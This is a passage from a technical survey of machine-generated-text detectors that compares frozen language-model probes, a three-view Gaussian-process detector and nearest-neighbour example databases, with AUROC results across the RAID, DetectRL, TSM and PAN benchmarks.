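| TSM (writing tasks) | 0.947 | 0.854 | 0.892 | 0.788 |

The probe had a higher AUROC than RoBERTa throughout. When the source changed, its AUROC fell much less than RoBERTa's on DetectRL and MultiSocial, but by a similar amount on RAID and TSM, where the probe scored higher mainly because it was already better on familiar text.

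Freezing the features may not explain the whole advantage. Llama-3-8B is more than 60 times as large as the RoBERTa in this test, and RoBERTa was trained for only two passes over 1,500 texts. On TSM, without transfer, a probe on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights also beat RoBERTa on all four tasks, so beating RoBERTa there doesn't require a huge model. None of these experiments included a Llama or Qwen model fine-tuned on the same texts. That comparison would show how much freezing contributes.

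Frozen features also don't guarantee good transfer. Quaremba and colleagues ran TextFluoroscopy, an earlier detector that trains a small neural network on a single middle layer, on the same Llama model. Its transfer AUROC nearly matched the probe's on DetectRL's news texts (0.940 against 0.944), but was between 0.405 and 0.563 on TSM's four tasks.

The transfer test included only the four strongest trained detectors, so it left out Binoculars, which needs no training. Its ordinary scores can still be compared with the transfer results because it has no training source to transfer from. Binoculars averaged 0.929 on DetectRL, below the probe but well above transferred RoBERTa, and only 0.558 on TSM.

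To find out why the probe transfers, the researchers compared the weights it learned on different sets. The weights pointed in very similar directions within each benchmark and in moderately similar directions across benchmarks. Probes trained on different sources therefore distinguish machine text in partly the same way, though the researchers do not conclude that one direction works everywhere. Every transfer test stayed within one benchmark, so it is unclear how well the probe would work across benchmarks, where the differences are larger and the classifiers of Shen and colleagues often failed. The paper reports no true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

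### How many labels a probe needs

Quaremba and colleagues tested the probe on one set from each benchmark. With 10 to 100 labelled texts, it came close to the AUROC it reached with all 1,500, and its results varied less between random samples than those of fine-tuned RoBERTa.

The training and test texts in this experiment came from the same set, so the result applies to a developer who labels a few texts from the new source and builds a probe for it. It doesn't show that a probe trained on 50 student essays would work on product reviews.

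The main experiment also used more data than a real support sample would provide. The researchers fitted the PCA on all 1,500 training texts, even when the classifier received only ten labels. A developer with plenty of unlabelled text from the new source could do the same, but PCA on 20 texts alone can yield at most 19 components, not 100. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment without PCA and found the same pattern, so the small number of labels was enough without the extra texts.

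Smirnov found a similar benefit with much smaller encoders. The following results are all for generators absent from the original training data:

| Classifier | Labelled texts from the new source | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the original data | none | 0.752 |
| Encoder fine-tuned on the original data | none | 0.831 |
| Probe trained on the new source | 25 per class | 0.893 |
| Probe trained on the new source | 50 per class | 0.929 |

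The paper's claim that a frozen probe does worse than fine-tuning applies to the top two rows, where both classifiers were trained on the same data. The probe with 25 labels per class wins because it was trained on examples from the source it is tested on, whereas the fine-tuned encoder was trained on about 30,000 texts from other sources. These results don't show whether the probe would still win if the encoder were also trained on the 50 new texts. Some of the probe's gain may come from training on the new source's human writing, not just the new generators' text.

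The probe overtook the fully fine-tuned detector with about 10 to 15 labels per class on each of ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Smirnov nevertheless warns that a probe on a single encoder is fragile, and recommends running probes on several encoders and taking the highest score. The developer then has to set one threshold on that highest score, because with separate thresholds the false positives from each encoder would add up.

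The few-label probe was also worse at separating machine text from formal student essays, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.97 for the fine-tuned detector, so it wrongly flags more of these essays at the same detection rate. A probe's support sample should therefore include formal human writing if the detector will be used on such writing.

Running Llama on the texts and training a probe took one to three minutes on one graphics processor. Classifying each new text still requires running the 8-billion-weight model, and the developer needs access to its internal activations, which commercial models don't provide. But the features don't have to come from the model that generated the text, so an open model can help detect text from a closed one.

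### Several kinds of evidence in one detector

A paraphraser may hide one sign of machine writing and leave others intact. Khan and Andrews therefore describe each text in three ways, which they call views, and train a separate classifier on each:

- The style view uses UAR, the frozen encoder that Rivera Soto and colleagues used to compare writing style. It averages the support sample's human embeddings and its machine embeddings, then measures how far a new text lies from each average. Two kinds of distance to two averages give four numbers.
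- The probability view contains two scores from untrained detectors, log-rank and Fast-DetectGPT.
- The structural view contains eight simple measurements, including the number of words, sentences and paragraphs, the average sentence length and the amount of punctuation.

In a test on RAID, combining the views gave a partial AUROC of 0.884 for false-positive rates up to 1%, compared with 0.773 for probability, the best single view. The structural view had 0.663, but it relies on length and paragraph breaks, so the human and machine texts in the support sample should match in both.

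#### Which examples must match

The human texts in the support sample have to come from the target domain because the style view compares every new text with their average. If that average came from news articles, forum posts would lie far from it whether a person or a machine wrote them. The machine texts can come from another generator, because a new generator's text can still lie far from the human average or have unusually predictable words, even though it may not lie close to the machine average.

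Khan and Andrews tested on one type of editing at a time, and the machine texts in the support sample covered all the benchmark's other types. On RAID, one generator also appeared only in the test.

#### Results with 32 texts per class

The table gives partial AUROC up to a 1% false-positive rate. Khan and Andrews fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same 64 texts. The last column shows the best of eight existing detectors, which used labels from the new source only to rescale their scores.

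| Test texts | Three views | RoBERTa | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID, news | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| RAID, Reddit | 0.775 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
| RAID, reviews | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.791 |
| DetectRL, paraphrased | 0.804 | 0.635 | 0.754 |
| DetectRL, small errors added | 0.758 | 0.603 | 0.634 |
| DetectRL, evasive prompts | 0.809 | 0.733 | 0.805 |
| PAN 2025, continued by a model | 0.612 | 0.539 | 0.684 |
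| PAN 2025, polished by a model | 0.610 | 0.562 | 0.605 |

The detector beat fine-tuned RoBERTa in every row, most clearly on DetectRL's paraphrased texts and those with added errors. On RAID, its lead was small compared with the variation between tests. Every detector did badly on PAN 2025, a contest on texts that people and models wrote together. A partial AUROC of 0.612 corresponds to catching about 23% of such texts, averaged over false-positive rates up to 1%. Fast-DetectGPT, which was not trained on the support sample, did better on human texts that a model had continued.

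All three views failed on some simple edits. After words were swapped for synonyms, the detector's partial AUROC on Reddit posts was only 0.560.

### Estimating when the detector is unsure

Each view's classifier is a Gaussian process, which assumes that texts with similar features should get similar scores. For a new text it calculates a mean score μ and a variance σ². The variance is small near the labelled texts and grows with distance from them. The probability that a machine wrote the text is

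p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ again converts a standard normal value into a probability. With μ = 2 and almost no variance, p is 0.98. With the same μ and a variance of 15, it is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. The classifier therefore becomes less certain about texts unlike those it has seen, whereas a fine-tuned RoBERTa can give them near-certain scores.

A logistic regression, trained on the half of the support sample that the Gaussian processes did not use, then combines the three probabilities.

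The Gaussian processes may contribute less to detection than the features do. In a separate comparison on DetectRL, Khan and Andrews trained a single logistic regression on all the features together. The Gaussian processes had a higher partial AUROC on paraphrased texts (0.866 against 0.833) and on texts with added errors, but logistic regression did better on evasive prompts (0.842 against 0.804) and on mixed texts.

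The paper describes the detector's probabilities as well calibrated, which would mean that about 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are machine-written. Its measurements only partly support this. On RAID's news, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual shares was 23.5 percentage points, wider than fine-tuned RoBERTa's 14.3, but the detector's average squared error was 0.052, slightly lower than RoBERTa's. These figures fit a detector that is usually right but too cautious. Excess caution is less harmful than near-certain mistakes about human writers, and it shrank with more labels. Still, with 32 texts per class, the probabilities are not accurate enough to take literally.

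The uncertainty was more useful for deciding when to abstain. Khan and Andrews first measured performance on the paraphrased RAID texts the detector was most certain about. Performance fell steadily as they added less certain texts, so abstaining on those would reduce errors. Several existing detectors instead did worse on the texts they were most certain about.

High variance can also indicate that a text lies far outside the support sample. When the style classifier was trained on English news, its variance rose sharply on Arabic news, but anyone can spot a change of language without a classifier. Khan and Andrews did not test whether the variance also rises for human writing from an unfamiliar English domain, where detectors have made many of their worst mistakes.

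### Databases that grow without retraining

A detector can also compare each new text with stored examples instead of using a trained final classifier. *DeTeCtive* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that first fine-tunes an encoder with contrastive training. This training places a model's texts closest to each other, next closest to texts from the same company's other models, then to texts by any other model, and farthest from human texts. After that, the encoder's weights stay fixed, and the detector adapts by adding examples to its database.

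The detector stores the embeddings of all its labelled training texts in a database. To classify a new text, it embeds the text, finds the k most similar stored embeddings, and takes a majority vote of their labels. When a new source appears, the developer runs labelled texts from it through the same encoder and adds their embeddings to the database.

Suppose that k is 3, the database contains only student essays, and the detector has to judge a product review that a person wrote. In this invented example, these are the three closest essays:

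| Stored text | Label | Similarity to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Essay A | machine | 0.82 |
| Essay B | machine | 0.80 |
| Essay C | human | 0.78 |

The vote is two to one for "machine", so the detector wrongly flags the review. The developer adds a labelled human review with a similarity of 0.95. This pushes essay C out of the closest three, but the vote stays two to one for "machine". A second human review, with a similarity of 0.93, pushes out essay B and changes the verdict to "human".

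Weighting the votes by closeness makes each added example count for more. If a neighbour with similarity s has a weight of 1 / (1 − s), the first added review has a weight of 20, while essays A and B have weights of 5.6 and 5. A single addition therefore makes the vote 65% "human". *FAID* uses a similar weighted vote among the 20 nearest texts. An unweighted vote among 20 would need at least 11 human neighbours for a "human" majority, and a small support sample may not supply that many.

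Guo and colleagues tested their database on MAGE. Adding texts from the new source raised average recall from 82.6% to 89.6% on unseen domains and from 92.2% to 93.0% on unseen generators. The gain was probably smaller for generators because the encoder already recognised most of the new ones. The added texts came from MAGE's large training sets, so this was not a few-shot test. Smaller additions also helped considerably on new domains, but Guo and colleagues give their sizes as proportions of the available data, not as numbers of texts.

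With *FAID*'s encoder, the weighted vote correctly classified 93.3% of texts from unseen generators as human, machine or mixed, compared with 85.4% for an ordinary vote. But it did worse than plain RoBERTa on the IELTS essays, so adding texts to the database may not be enough to adapt the classifier to a new domain, especially if the encoder places that domain's human and machine texts close together.

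*FAID* also stores unlabelled texts that the detector receives in use. This saves people from labelling them, but the detector must label each text itself before using it to classify others. If it wrongly stores a student's essay as machine-written, that essay can lead it to flag similar essays by other students. A developer can avoid this problem by adding only texts of known origin, and can undo a labelling mistake by deleting the entry.

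*FAID*'s database of about 83,000 embeddings needs only about 200 megabytes of storage, and a lookup takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Because a simple search takes longer as the database grows, *DETree* (2025) compresses the stored examples into a smaller set of representative points. It also rebuilds the database with a few texts from the target domain, and reports that this significantly improves detection there.
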